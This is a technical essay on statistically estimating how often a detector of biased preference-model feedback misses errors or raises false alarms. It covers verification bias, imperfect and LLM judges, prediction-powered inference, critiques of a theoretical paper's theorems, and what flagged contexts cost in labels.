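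Medical researchers call the mistake in the raw figures *verification bias*. Doctors usually give the definitive test, such as a biopsy, to patients whose screening test was abnormal, so they learn little about the cases that screening missed. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. According to *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, it uses the proportions of verified patients with and without the condition to calculate the expected numbers among unverified patients. The last row of the table uses this method.

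Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a similar example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 patients, 100 have abnormal scans. Doctors biopsy 75 of those and find disease in 50. They biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in five. Among biopsied patients, the scan is abnormal in 91% of those with disease and normal in 58% of those without it. Correcting for verification bias changes these estimates to 57% and 91%.

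The correction assumes that nothing except the test result affects which contexts get verified. A developer can guarantee this by choosing contexts at random within each group. If the developer instead verified unflagged contexts that users had complained about, and 10% were in the target set, the calculation would give 9,200 missed contexts and a τ of only 0.30.

The same people should also judge both groups, without knowing which contexts the detector flagged. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a test looks better on both measures when its positive results are checked with a better reference test than its negative ones. If experts judged the flagged contexts and ordinary raters who share the preference model's biases judged the others, the raters would overlook the errors that the detector missed, and τ would look close to 1.

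The robotics study described earlier avoided verification bias because its simulator had measured the outcome for every candidate. Gaikwad suggests estimating α "via audit sampling and density estimation" on the flagged contexts. If that means counting only the target contexts among the flagged ones, the estimate here would be 4% instead of 5.8%.

### How uncertain is τ?

The false positive rate is easy to estimate in this example, with a standard error of about 0.002, because nearly all contexts are outside the target set and the flagged sample is large enough to estimate the number of false alarms. The estimate of τ is less precise because it depends on the eight errors in the unflagged sample. An exact 95% interval for 8 in 400 runs from about 0.9% to 3.9%, or roughly 800 to 3,600 missed contexts. If the flagged total stays at 4,000, τ could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.83.

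In Cronin and Vickers' scan example, finding one missed case instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

A small sample of unflagged contexts also tends to inflate the estimate of τ. If the developer adjudicated only 50 unflagged contexts, they would have a 0.98^50 = 36% chance of finding no errors, and the estimate of τ would then be 1. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, notes that this gives people who evaluate their own search systems a perverse incentive to keep the sample small. *Recall*, the share of relevant documents that a search finds, is the same quantity as τ. In one of Webber's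 examples, with 100 documents sampled from each group, the true recall was 0.25, but the estimates averaged 0.31.

When Webber compared several kinds of interval in a scenario modelled on searches for legal evidence, the usual 95% intervals based on the normal curve contained the true recall only 86% of the time on average. For one real search, the upper limit was an impossible 107%. The most reliable method uses the sample to simulate many plausible counts of relevant documents in each group, calculates recall for each simulation, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. When the samples are small relative to the groups, as they are here, the developer can draw the flagged rate from a beta distribution with parameters 200.5 and 200.5, and the unflagged rate from one with parameters 8.5 and 392.5. This gives about the same range for τ as the simple calculation above.

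The developer could narrow the range without paying for more adjudications by moving some of them to the unflagged group. The standard error of τ is roughly

τ(1 − τ) × √(a² + b²),

where a and b are the relative standard errors of the flagged and unflagged totals. With 400 contexts in each sample, a is 5% and b is 35%, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group.

| Flagged contexts adjudicated | Unflagged contexts adjudicated | Standard error of τ | Standard error of precision |
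|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 0.076 | 0.025 |
| 160 | 640 | 0.062 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 700 | 0.061 | 0.050 |

The best split for τ is 100 flagged and 700 unflagged contexts, but it doubles the standard error of precision. Webber found that giving 80% of the budget to the unretrieved documents worked well for recall in a range of cases, but warned that it makes precision harder to estimate. A simple random sample of 800 contexts would include about 64 flagged and 736 unflagged ones, and after weighting it would also give a standard error of 0.062. Sampling the two groups separately therefore doesn't guarantee a better estimate. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) includes one set of results, with 100 to 600 labels, in which sampling separate groups gave about the same error as simple random sampling, or slightly more.

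All these intervals assume that the contexts are independent. If the eight errors are rewordings of two questions, the true uncertainty is larger.

### When the adjudicators make mistakes

Even a low rate of mistaken verdicts matters among the unflagged contexts, because so few of them are in the target set. Let *sensitivity* be the share of target contexts that adjudicators recognise, and *specificity* the share of other contexts that they correctly rule out. If both are known, a formula published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 recovers the true rate:

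true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The apparent error rate among unflagged contexts was 2%. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99, the true rate is 0.01 / 0.89 = 1.1%. With a specificity of 0.98, the true rate is zero, because adjudicators who wrongly find errors in 2% of contexts would report a 2% rate even if the detector had missed nothing.

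| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate, flagged | True rate, unflagged | τ | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2.0% | 0.685 | 0.042 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 55% | 1.1% | 0.81 | 0.038 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 55% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.038 |

The last two rows differ by one percentage point of specificity. To tell a 1% rate of false verdicts from a 2% rate, the developer would need about 980 contexts known to be outside the target set, by the same formula that gave 36 labels.

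Having better judges recheck the eight unflagged contexts that the adjudicators placed in the target set takes far less work. If specificity is 0.99, about four of the eight are mistakes, which a careful recheck would remove. It wouldn't find target contexts that the adjudicators missed, but at a sensitivity of 0.9 they miss only about one in ten.

The 36-label test also makes errors. It detects 80% of contexts where q is 0.6, and it wrongly finds overconfidence in 2.5% of calibrated contexts (the other half of the 5% are false findings of underconfidence). On 400 unflagged contexts with no errors, it would report about ten errors. A one-sided test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99 needs 61 labels per context, or 48,800 for the full example.

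A test that stops early would need fewer labels. Gaikwad proposes a *sequential probability ratio test* for deciding which way the feedback is biased, but it also suits adjudication. The auditor starts with a ratio of 1, multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 each time a judge agrees with the model and by 0.4/0.2 = 2 each time one disagrees, and stops when it rises above 90 or falls below 0.101. If the first eight labels all agree with the model, the ratio falls to 0.1001 and the auditor accepts the context as calibrated. By the standard approximation, this test has about the same error rates as the 61-label test but takes an average of 24 labels when q is 0.8 and 36 when it is 0.6.

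Sometimes no better judges are available to check the adjudicators against. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that the error rates of two imperfect tests can still be estimated if both tests are used on two populations in which the condition is not equally common. Each population gives three independent numbers (the shares of cases where both tests are positive, only the first is, and only the second is). That makes six numbers for six unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities, and the condition's true rate in each population).

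Here the two tests could be separate teams of adjudicators, and the two populations could be the flagged and unflagged contexts. If both teams have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99, they will agree that about four of the 400 unflagged contexts are in the target set and disagree on about nine. Disagreements are a large share of the contexts that either team places in the target set, which shows that many of the positive verdicts are mistakes.

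The method assumes that each team does better than chance, has the same error rates in both populations, and makes its mistakes independently of the other. The last assumption is the most likely to fail. Two teams that share every bias will never disagree, so the calculation will give both an error rate of zero. The same would happen if the two tests were a detector and a near copy of it.

### Help from an AI judge

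An AI judge could label all 100,000 contexts at little cost. Suppose it correctly labels 80% of target contexts and 90% of the others. It would place 3,600 flagged and about 10,500 unflagged contexts in the target set, so a developer who didn't correct for its errors would estimate τ at 3,600 / 14,100 = 0.26 instead of 0.685.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to LLM judges and derives confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena by estimating how often people preferred each of six chatbots to its opponents. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the bias for all six, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 95–99% of the time.

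The correction requires human labels, though, and the developer could instead estimate the rate from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues examined seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to beat that simpler approach, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. By their formula, with equal sensitivity and specificity and a large sample, a judge has to be right at least 85% of the time to help estimate a 50% rate, such as the one among flagged contexts here, and about 98% of the time to help estimate the 2% rate among unflagged contexts.

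*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the same data. It takes the AI judge's average verdict over all contexts and adds the average difference between human and AI verdicts on a random sample that both have judged. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the result is unbiased even if the judge is biased. A newer version, PPI++, multiplies the AI verdicts by a number λ to reduce the variance. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels.

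Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. But its variance can still be higher than that of human labels alone. For the judge above, among the unflagged contexts, their formula gives the original version of prediction-powered inference almost five times the variance of human labels alone, because the judge's false alarms far outnumber the real errors.

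PPI++ avoids that loss by giving the judge less weight. It reduces the variance by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between human and AI verdicts, which is 0.49 in the flagged group and only 0.10 in the unflagged group. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses this gain as an *effective sample size*, the number of human labels that would give an equally narrow interval without the judge. The effective sample size is about 750 for the 400 flagged labels, but only about 440 for the 400 labels in the unflagged group, where the developer needs the gain most.

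*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) likewise reports that gains from PPI++ are often small or negligible in practice, and that prediction quality usually varies from one kind of case to another. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* warns that the normal approximation behind the usual intervals gets worse with few labels, and recommends resampling methods instead. That warning applies to an estimate based on eight errors. Developers can plan for the gain in advance using the sample-size formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which reduce to the classical ones when the predictions carry no information.

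The weighted estimate in the running example already belongs to this family. Chen and colleagues show that the most efficient estimator replaces each automated verdict with the average human verdict for cases like it, which is equivalent to PPI++ for yes-or-no verdicts. If the automated verdict is the detector's own flag, the replacements are 50% and 2%, and their average over all 100,000 contexts is 5.8%. An AI judge helps only if it adds information beyond the flag. A detector is a yes-or-no classifier, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Zou, Witten and Williamson that extends prediction-powered inference to evaluating such classifiers.

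Borrowing a judge's error rates from another dataset saves labels, but it relies on the judge's sensitivity and specificity staying the same. Lee and colleagues show that, under this condition, the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid when the true rate changes, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that sensitivity and specificity may change. On biology questions, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 when the judge Mistral Large graded one model's answers and 0.09 when it graded another's. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by this quantity, so when it is small, small errors in the estimated error rates cause large errors in the result. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for two models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

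The detector example is just as sensitive to the judge's assumed specificity. The AI judge gives an apparent rate of 11.4% among unflagged contexts. If the developer borrows a specificity of 0.92 when the true value is 0.90, the corrected rate is 4.7% and τ is estimated at 0.48. If the borrowed value is 0.88, the corrected rate is below zero and τ is estimated at 1. The developer should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately in each group, but the 400 unflagged contexts include only eight from the target set, far too few to measure sensitivity well.

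### Choosing a threshold and reusing the test set

Changing the cutoff changes τ and φ, but one audit can estimate both rates at several cutoffs if the developer samples by score. Suppose 12,000 of the 92,000 unflagged contexts scored just below the cutoff, and 10% of them are in the target set, compared with 0.8% of the other 80,000. That makes 1,200 + 640 = 1,840 missed contexts, as before.

| Contexts flagged | τ | φ | Precision |
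|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.685 | 0.042 | 50% |
| 20,000 | 0.89 | 0.157 | 26% |

The lower cutoff catches 1,200 more target contexts but raises 10,800 more false alarms, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed context is compared with a wasted label. Sampling by score also makes the estimates more precise. If the developer takes about 134 of the 400 unflagged adjudications from the near misses and the rest from the lower scores, the standard error of the number missed falls from 644 to 536. Reaching 536 without separating the two bands would take about 580 adjudications instead of 400.

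The developer should use the threshold part of the audit to choose the cutoff and to choose between detectors, and the test part to estimate the rates. If 20 detectors all have a true τ of 0.685, and their test estimates are independent with a standard error of 0.076, the highest estimate will be about 0.83 on average. In practice this inflation would be smaller, because the detectors would share test contexts and their estimates would be correlated. Estimating the chosen detector's τ on a fresh sample removes the inflation.

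Adjudications are expensive, but a developer can reuse old ones to test a new detector if it recorded how likely each context was to be sampled. In the running example, each adjudicated context from the flagged group represents 20 contexts, and each one from the unflagged group represents 230. If a new detector flags 180 of the 200 target contexts found in the flagged group and three of the eight found in the unflagged group, its estimated τ is (180 × 20 + 3 × 230) / 5,840 = 0.73. Flagging one more of the eight would raise the estimate by 0.04.

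This test is fair only if nobody used those contexts to improve the detector. A developer who reads the eight misses and adds a feature to catch them will get a better score even if the detector finds no more errors elsewhere. Using earlier verdicts to choose which contexts to adjudicate next causes a related problem. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assumes the sampling plan doesn't depend on earlier results, although some newer methods allow such dependence.

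### Planted errors

A developer can also test a detector on errors introduced deliberately. For example, the developer could reverse the training labels on every prompt about cooking, retrain the preference model, audit it, build a detector in the usual way, and count how many cooking prompts the detector flags. Because the developer already knows which contexts are affected, estimating τ for this error doesn't require hundreds of adjudications. A simpler version skips the retraining and raises the preference model's predictions from, say, 70% to 90% on a chosen group of audited contexts. This tests whether the detector can learn an error from the residuals, but not whether the preference model would learn that error from biased labels.

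The developer should first check that the preference model learned the planted error from the reversed labels, because otherwise the detector has nothing to find. If the model did learn a large and obvious error and the detector misses it, something is wrong with the features, the fitting method or the size of the audit. Planting errors of different sizes, in both common and rare kinds of prompt, would show roughly how large an error must be for the detector to find it in each.

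A high score on planted errors is much less informative. Cooking prompts share an obvious vocabulary, but a natural error may have no clear boundary or may depend on the responses. A detector could flag 95% of the planted errors and still have a τ of 0.685 for natural ones.

Planted errors are also a poor way to measure φ, because some of the flags on other contexts will be natural errors. In the running example, a developer who planted a few more errors and assumed that the original 100,000 contexts contained none would count all 8,000 flags on them as false alarms and estimate φ at 0.08, almost twice the true figure. Another limitation is that developers can only plant errors they have thought of.

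## How many labels does a detector with given rates save?

Suppose a detector flags 70% of the hard contexts and 4% of the others, roughly the rates in the worked example above. In Gaikwad's model, a learner with this detector would need about 500 labels to find out which responses are better. It would need about 115 with a perfect detector and between 6,400 and 46,000 with none, depending on how it spread them. These counts exclude the audit that produces the detector, which can require more labels than the detector saves. The counts come from redoing Gaikwad's calculation, because the paper's theorems don't measure the saving.

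### The three theorems

Gaikwad imagines two possible worlds that differ only on the hard set. Each hard context has two responses. In one world the first response is better throughout the hard set, and in the other world the second is. In all other contexts the two responses are equally good and annotators split evenly between them. The learner has to work out which world it is in. Besides α, the theorems use four quantities:

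- ε is how far annotators lean from an even split on hard contexts. If ε is 0.1, they split 60–40.
- γ is the value that the learner loses on average by choosing the response that suits the wrong world.
- η is the average loss that the learner will accept. If γ/η is 10, it can afford to pick the wrong world 10% of the time.
- κ(ε) is the amount of information that one label from a hard context gives about the world. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. If the first response wins with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other, κ(ε) = 2ε ln((1 + 2ε) / (1 − 2ε)), or about 8ε².

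The first theorem is a lower bound for a learner without an oracle. After n labels on contexts that arrive at random, in at least one of the two worlds,

average loss ≥ (γ/4) e^(−nακ(ε)).

On average, only nα of the n labels come from hard contexts. The others have the same distribution in both worlds, so the n labels carry at most nακ(ε) of information about which world is the true one. By a standard inequality, any decision rule therefore picks the wrong world with probability at least ¼e^(−nακ(ε)) in at least one of the two worlds, and each wrong choice results in a loss of γ.

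The second theorem says that a learner with the calibration oracle can keep its loss below η with

n = ln(γ/η) / (2αε²).

Here the learner follows the majority of m labels, all from hard contexts. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, the chance of a wrong majority is at most e^(−2mε²). The average loss is therefore at most γe^(−2mε²), which equals η when m = ln(γ/η) / (2ε²). Only a share α of contexts is hard, so the learner must go through about m/α contexts to find m hard ones.

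The third theorem covers an imperfect detector. Only a share ατ of contexts is both hard and flagged, so the learner has to go through m/(ατ) contexts, 1/τ times as many as with a perfect detector.

### Do the theorems show a saving?

The paper doesn't contain any of the checks that follow. Take α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and γ/η = 10. Solving the first theorem for n shows that a learner without the oracle needs at least

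ln(10/4) / (0.05 × 0.0811) = 226 labels.

The second theorem gives an upper bound of 2.303 / (2 × 0.05 × 0.01) = 2,303 contexts for a learner with the oracle. These results are compatible with the oracle making no difference. Other values of α and ε don't rule this out either, because both formulas grow in proportion to 1/(αε²).

The first proof can't show a difference between learners with and without the oracle because the world is its only unknown. Knowing which contexts are hard doesn't change the information in the labels, so the bound of 226 applies to both.

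In Gaikwad's theorem, the minimum loss falls exponentially as labels accumulate. With the values above, dividing that loss by ten takes only 2.303 / 0.00406 = 568 more labels. Gaikwad writes in the abstract that learning without the oracle takes "exponentially many samples exp(n*alpha*epsilon^2)", and that the oracle overcomes this "exponential barrier", but n is already the number of samples.

The oracle saves many labels if the learner can't otherwise tell hard contexts from easy ones. If the learner collects one label per context, each label leans by only αε = 0.005 on average and carries about 8 × 0.005² = 0.0002 of information. The same inequality then requires at least 0.916 / 0.0002 ≈ 4,600 labels, and this number grows as 1/(α²ε²). The oracle's advantage therefore grows as a power of 1/α, not exponentially.

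The theorem about imperfect detectors has two further problems. One step in its proof is the false claim that precision v can't exceed τ. A detector that flags half of the hard contexts and nothing else has τ = 0.5, φ = 0 and v = 1.

The other problem, which matters more in practice, is that the proof counts the contexts the learner goes through, not the labels it requests. False alarms don't delay the next hard context, so φ drops out of the formula. By this count, a detector that flags everything (τ = 1, φ = 1) is as good as the oracle, even though the learner would have to request a label on every context.

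The second version of the paper has a different lower bound, which is also flawed. Under this bound, the loss is at least γ/5 for any hard set of up to a quarter of all contexts, provided there are few enough labels. But in that version γ applies only within the hard set, so a wrong choice results in an average loss of 2αγ, where α is the hard set's share of contexts. With α at 0.05, the loss is 0.1γ, which is below the claimed minimum of 0.2γ.

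### Which labels would settle the question?

All these counts assume that labels on hard contexts differ between the two worlds. Read literally, the third version of the paper doesn't satisfy this assumption. If annotators choose the first response 60% of the time in both worlds, they are usually right in one world and usually wrong in the other. Collecting more of these labels would only confirm that annotators like the first response. κ(ε) would be zero, and the oracle wouldn't help. Flattery is a realistic example, because raters who like agreement will choose the response that agrees with the user, whether the user is right or wrong.

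The second version describes a different kind of bias, in which annotators choose the better response only 40% of the time, whichever response that is. Their labels do differ between the worlds, so a learner that knows they are wrong more often than right can reverse them. A learner that trusts them becomes more confident in the wrong response as it sees more labels. The learner can't tell from the flag alone whether to trust the labels or reverse them.

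The proof of the oracle theorem in the second version also assumes that the annotators' labels are the true difference in quality plus a smaller bias, so that a majority vote is right with enough votes. This assumption contradicts that version's description of the annotators.

That version also contains a proposition that an oracle gives no extra information about the world if its output depends only on labels the learner already has. This limit applies to a detector that compares two models trained on the learner's existing labels, but not to one trained on careful audit labels.

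The extra labels are therefore useful only when they come from judges without the bias. In the counts below, these judges are assumed to choose the better response 60% of the time on hard contexts and to split evenly elsewhere.

### Counting labels instead of contexts

With a perfect detector, every label comes from a hard context, so the learner needs m = 2.303 / (2 × 0.1²) = 115 labels. With τ = 0.7 and φ = 0.04, the precision is

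v = (0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.04) = 0.035 / 0.073 = 0.48.

To get 115 labels from hard contexts, the learner has to buy about 115 / 0.48 = 240. That still isn't enough, because it can't tell which labels came from false alarms, and those add noise to the vote. Across all the flagged contexts, judges lean towards the better response by vε = 0.048 instead of 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

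m = ln(γ/η) / (2v²ε²) = 115 / 0.48² ≈ 500 labels.

Without a detector, v is α, so the same test needs 115 / 0.05² = 46,000 labels, 92 times as many as with the imperfect detector.

This comparison overstates the detector's advantage, because a learner without one can do better by labelling the same context many times. By the sample-size formula used earlier for adjudication, 194 labels are enough to distinguish a 60–40 split from an even one, with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. The learner tests one context after another, repeats the test wherever it detects an uneven split, and stops when a repeat finds a split in the same direction.

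A hard context passes both tests with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and an easy one with probability 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.00125. The learner therefore tries 1 / (0.05 × 0.64 + 0.95 × 0.00125) = 30.1 contexts on average and repeats the test on 8.75% of them. That takes 30.1 × 1.0875 × 194 ≈ 6,400 labels.

| Method | Labels bought | Contexts examined |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 115 | 2,300 |
| Detector with τ = 0.7 and φ = 0.04 | 500 | 6,900 |
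| No detector, many labels per context | 6,400 | 30 |
| No detector, one label per context | 46,000 | 46,000 |

The detector cuts the number of labels by a factor of 13 compared with the better alternative. Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose upper bound on the error rate, so by the normal approximation all four methods pick the wrong world less than 2% of the time. A learner that accepted an actual error rate of 10% would need only about 40 labels instead of 115, and the label counts for the other two majority votes would fall in the same proportion.

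The number of labels is more sensitive to false alarms than to misses. Raising τ from 0.7 to 0.9 reduces it from 500 to about 390. Lowering φ from 0.04 to 0.02 instead reduces it to about 270, while raising φ to 0.10 increases it to 1,600. When 5% of contexts are hard, each percentage point of φ adds 19 times as many flags as a percentage point of τ.

### Adding the cost of the audit

Suppose the developer builds the detector from 2,000 audit labels and adjudicates 800 more contexts to estimate its rates. If answers are easy to check, one label per context is enough, so the audit takes 2,800 labels. The detector saves 45,500 labels compared with labelling each context once, so it saves money if an audit label costs less than 16 times as much as a label it saves. Compared with labelling the same contexts many times, it saves only 5,900 labels, and an audit label must cost less than about twice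 as much as a label it saves.

For matters of taste, the stricter adjudication described earlier would take 48,800 labels, more than labelling everything without a detector.

In Gaikwad's model, the audit may make the detector unnecessary. If careful judges always pick the better response on hard contexts and split evenly elsewhere, they will choose the response that suits the true world on 52.5% of the 2,000 audit pairs. The standard error is 1.1 percentage points, so the developer can identify the true world from the audit labels alone, with an error rate of about 1%, before training any classifier.

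A detector is more likely to be worth building when the developer can reuse it, for example on a stream of new prompts or on many kinds of error that need separate answers. The saving is then easier to calculate. If each flagged context gets one careful label, the developer needs an average of 1/v = 2.1 labels to reach each hard context, compared with 1/α = 20 when choosing contexts at random.

### The contexts that the detector misses

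Misses seem harmless in the two-world model. Once the learner has identified which world it is in, it can choose the same response in every context, including the hard contexts that the detector missed. This does no harm in easy contexts, where both responses are equally good.

Real errors don't usually share a single answer. If a detector finds 70% of the hard contexts and judges then correct the preference model on only those, the other 30% stay wrong. If every hard context matters equally, the loss can't fall below 0.3γ, however many labels the developer buys for the flagged contexts. Reaching the target of 0.1γ in the example above would require a τ of at least 0.9.

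Retraining may fix errors in some of the contexts the detector missed, since Xu and colleagues' reward model applied human corrections to pairs that no human had labelled. But this depends on how closely the missed contexts resemble the flagged ones, and the detector probably missed many of them because they looked different.

Earlier research on learning from cheap and expensive labels treats misses as a lasting source of error. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, give the example of medical images that either a physician or a less reliable resident can label. Their algorithm trains a *difference classifier* to predict where the two would disagree, then uses the physician's labels for those images and the resident's for the rest.

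When the difference classifier misses a disagreement, the resident's mistake can enter the training data, and collecting more data the same way doesn't remove it. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore train the classifier to flag as few images as possible while keeping misses below a set limit. The missed disagreements, as a share of all cases, can be roughly no larger than the extra error the user will accept. In the running example, missed hard contexts make up 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5% of all contexts, so a developer who wanted less than 1% extra error would need a higher τ.

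Their count of expensive labels includes the ones used to train the difference classifier, which Gaikwad's theorem leaves out. When even the best final classifier makes some mistakes, halving the permitted extra error roughly quadruples the labels needed for the main task but only doubles those needed for the difference classifier. The difference classifier's share of the labels therefore shrinks as the permitted extra error gets smaller. In the worst case, the difference classifier has to flag nearly everything and the method saves no labels.

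These results describe how the number of labels needed grows, and they aren't a practical estimate of how many to collect. The algorithm's formula can require about 15 million training labels for a permitted error of 10%, a failure probability of 5% and the simplest nontrivial kind of difference classifier.

*Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2022) uses a sample of expensive labels to measure how reliable the cheap ones are, instead of using a difference classifier. Its algorithm then buys expensive labels at random, more often when the cheap labels are worse, and uses them to correct the average error of the cheap ones. Prediction-powered inference makes a similar correction. Any case the learner is still unsure about has some chance of getting an expensive label, so the method has no fixed group of missed cases.

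In one test on distorted images of handwritten digits, the cheap labels came from classifiers trained on other kinds of distortion. The method needed about 40% as many expensive labels as random sampling, and 56% as many as a standard method that selects the most uncertain images. However, its theory works best when cheap labels are about equally reliable across the cases in question, which is not true when their errors are concentrated in a hard set. A developer could combine the two approaches by sending most expensive labels to flagged contexts and a small random share to the rest.

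### What to do with a flag

The developer could respond to a flag by collecting more labels, passing the case to a better judge, leaving it out of training, or changing the preference model's answer automatically. The balance between τ and φ depends on which of these the developer chooses.

When a developer buys labels for flagged items, a false alarm wastes a label but does no other harm. φ therefore determines most of the cost, while τ limits how many errors the developer can fix. If the budget can cover every flag, it makes sense to accept more false alarms to get a higher τ.

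**Escalation.** *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* illustrates how much a better judge can add. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a leading reward model was right 46.6% of the time, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time. R1 is too slow to judge every pair during training, so the system sends it only pairs that are unlike the reward model's training data. It doesn't escalate a pair just because the two responses seem close in quality, since a better judge may not be able to settle a real difference in taste.

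This selection rule gave better results than sending the same number of random pairs. It would be much less useful against a bias that is common in the training data, because pairs with that bias would resemble the training pairs.

Other signals may be hardly better than chance. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested ways to choose which of 500 prompts to escalate. Choosing the prompts with the smallest gaps between scores achieved only 5% of the best possible gain. Asking the judge for confidence intervals and choosing the prompts with the widest ones achieved 26%. The paper recommends random selection as a strong baseline.

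When the number of escalations is fixed, precision matters most. With v at 0.48, 100 escalations reach 48 hard contexts on average, compared with five if the developer picks at random. A higher τ helps only if the developer can escalate the additional flags.

A developer can abstain on flagged prompts by leaving them out of preference training or having the finished system pass them to a person. A false alarm then loses some useful training or takes a little of someone's time, whereas a miss lets the error through. This favours a high τ when errors are dangerous. In the earlier example, lowering the cutoff caught 1,200 more target contexts but added 10,800 false alarms. That would be worthwhile here if an error did more than nine times as much harm as an unnecessary abstention.

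Gaikwad also analyses a milder option, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of every flagged context so that optimisation doesn't make hard contexts more common. The penalty's initial effect depends on τ − φ. In the earlier example, where hard contexts score 1 and all others 0, a penalty of 1 / (0.7 − 0.04) = 1.5 points initially stops the share of hard contexts from growing. With this penalty, the share rises from 5% to only 6% at λ = 1, compared with 13% without it. At λ = 3 it still reaches 25%, compared with 51%, and the detector missed nearly all of those hard contexts.

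This penalty wouldn't work in ordinary chatbot training, because an x-only flag would lower the score of every response to a prompt by the same amount. The developer could instead limit how far the chatbot drifts from its starting policy on flagged prompts.

Correction, which changes the preference model's answer without asking anyone, is the riskiest use because a false alarm can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Xu and colleagues reserved it for the most extreme pairs in their ranking.

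Suppose the preference model is right on 30% of pairs in hard contexts and 80% elsewhere, as in the opening example about mistaken beliefs. Reversing its choice raises accuracy by 40 percentage points in a hard context and lowers it by 60 in any other, so reversing every flagged choice improves overall accuracy only if the detector's precision exceeds 60%. With one pair in each of 100,000 contexts, the detector with τ = 0.7 and φ = 0.04 would flag 3,500 hard contexts and 3,800 others. Reversing those choices would gain 3,500 × 0.4 = 1,400 correct choices and lose 3,800 × 0.6 = 2,280. With φ at 0.02, the loss would fall to 1,140, for a net gain of 260.
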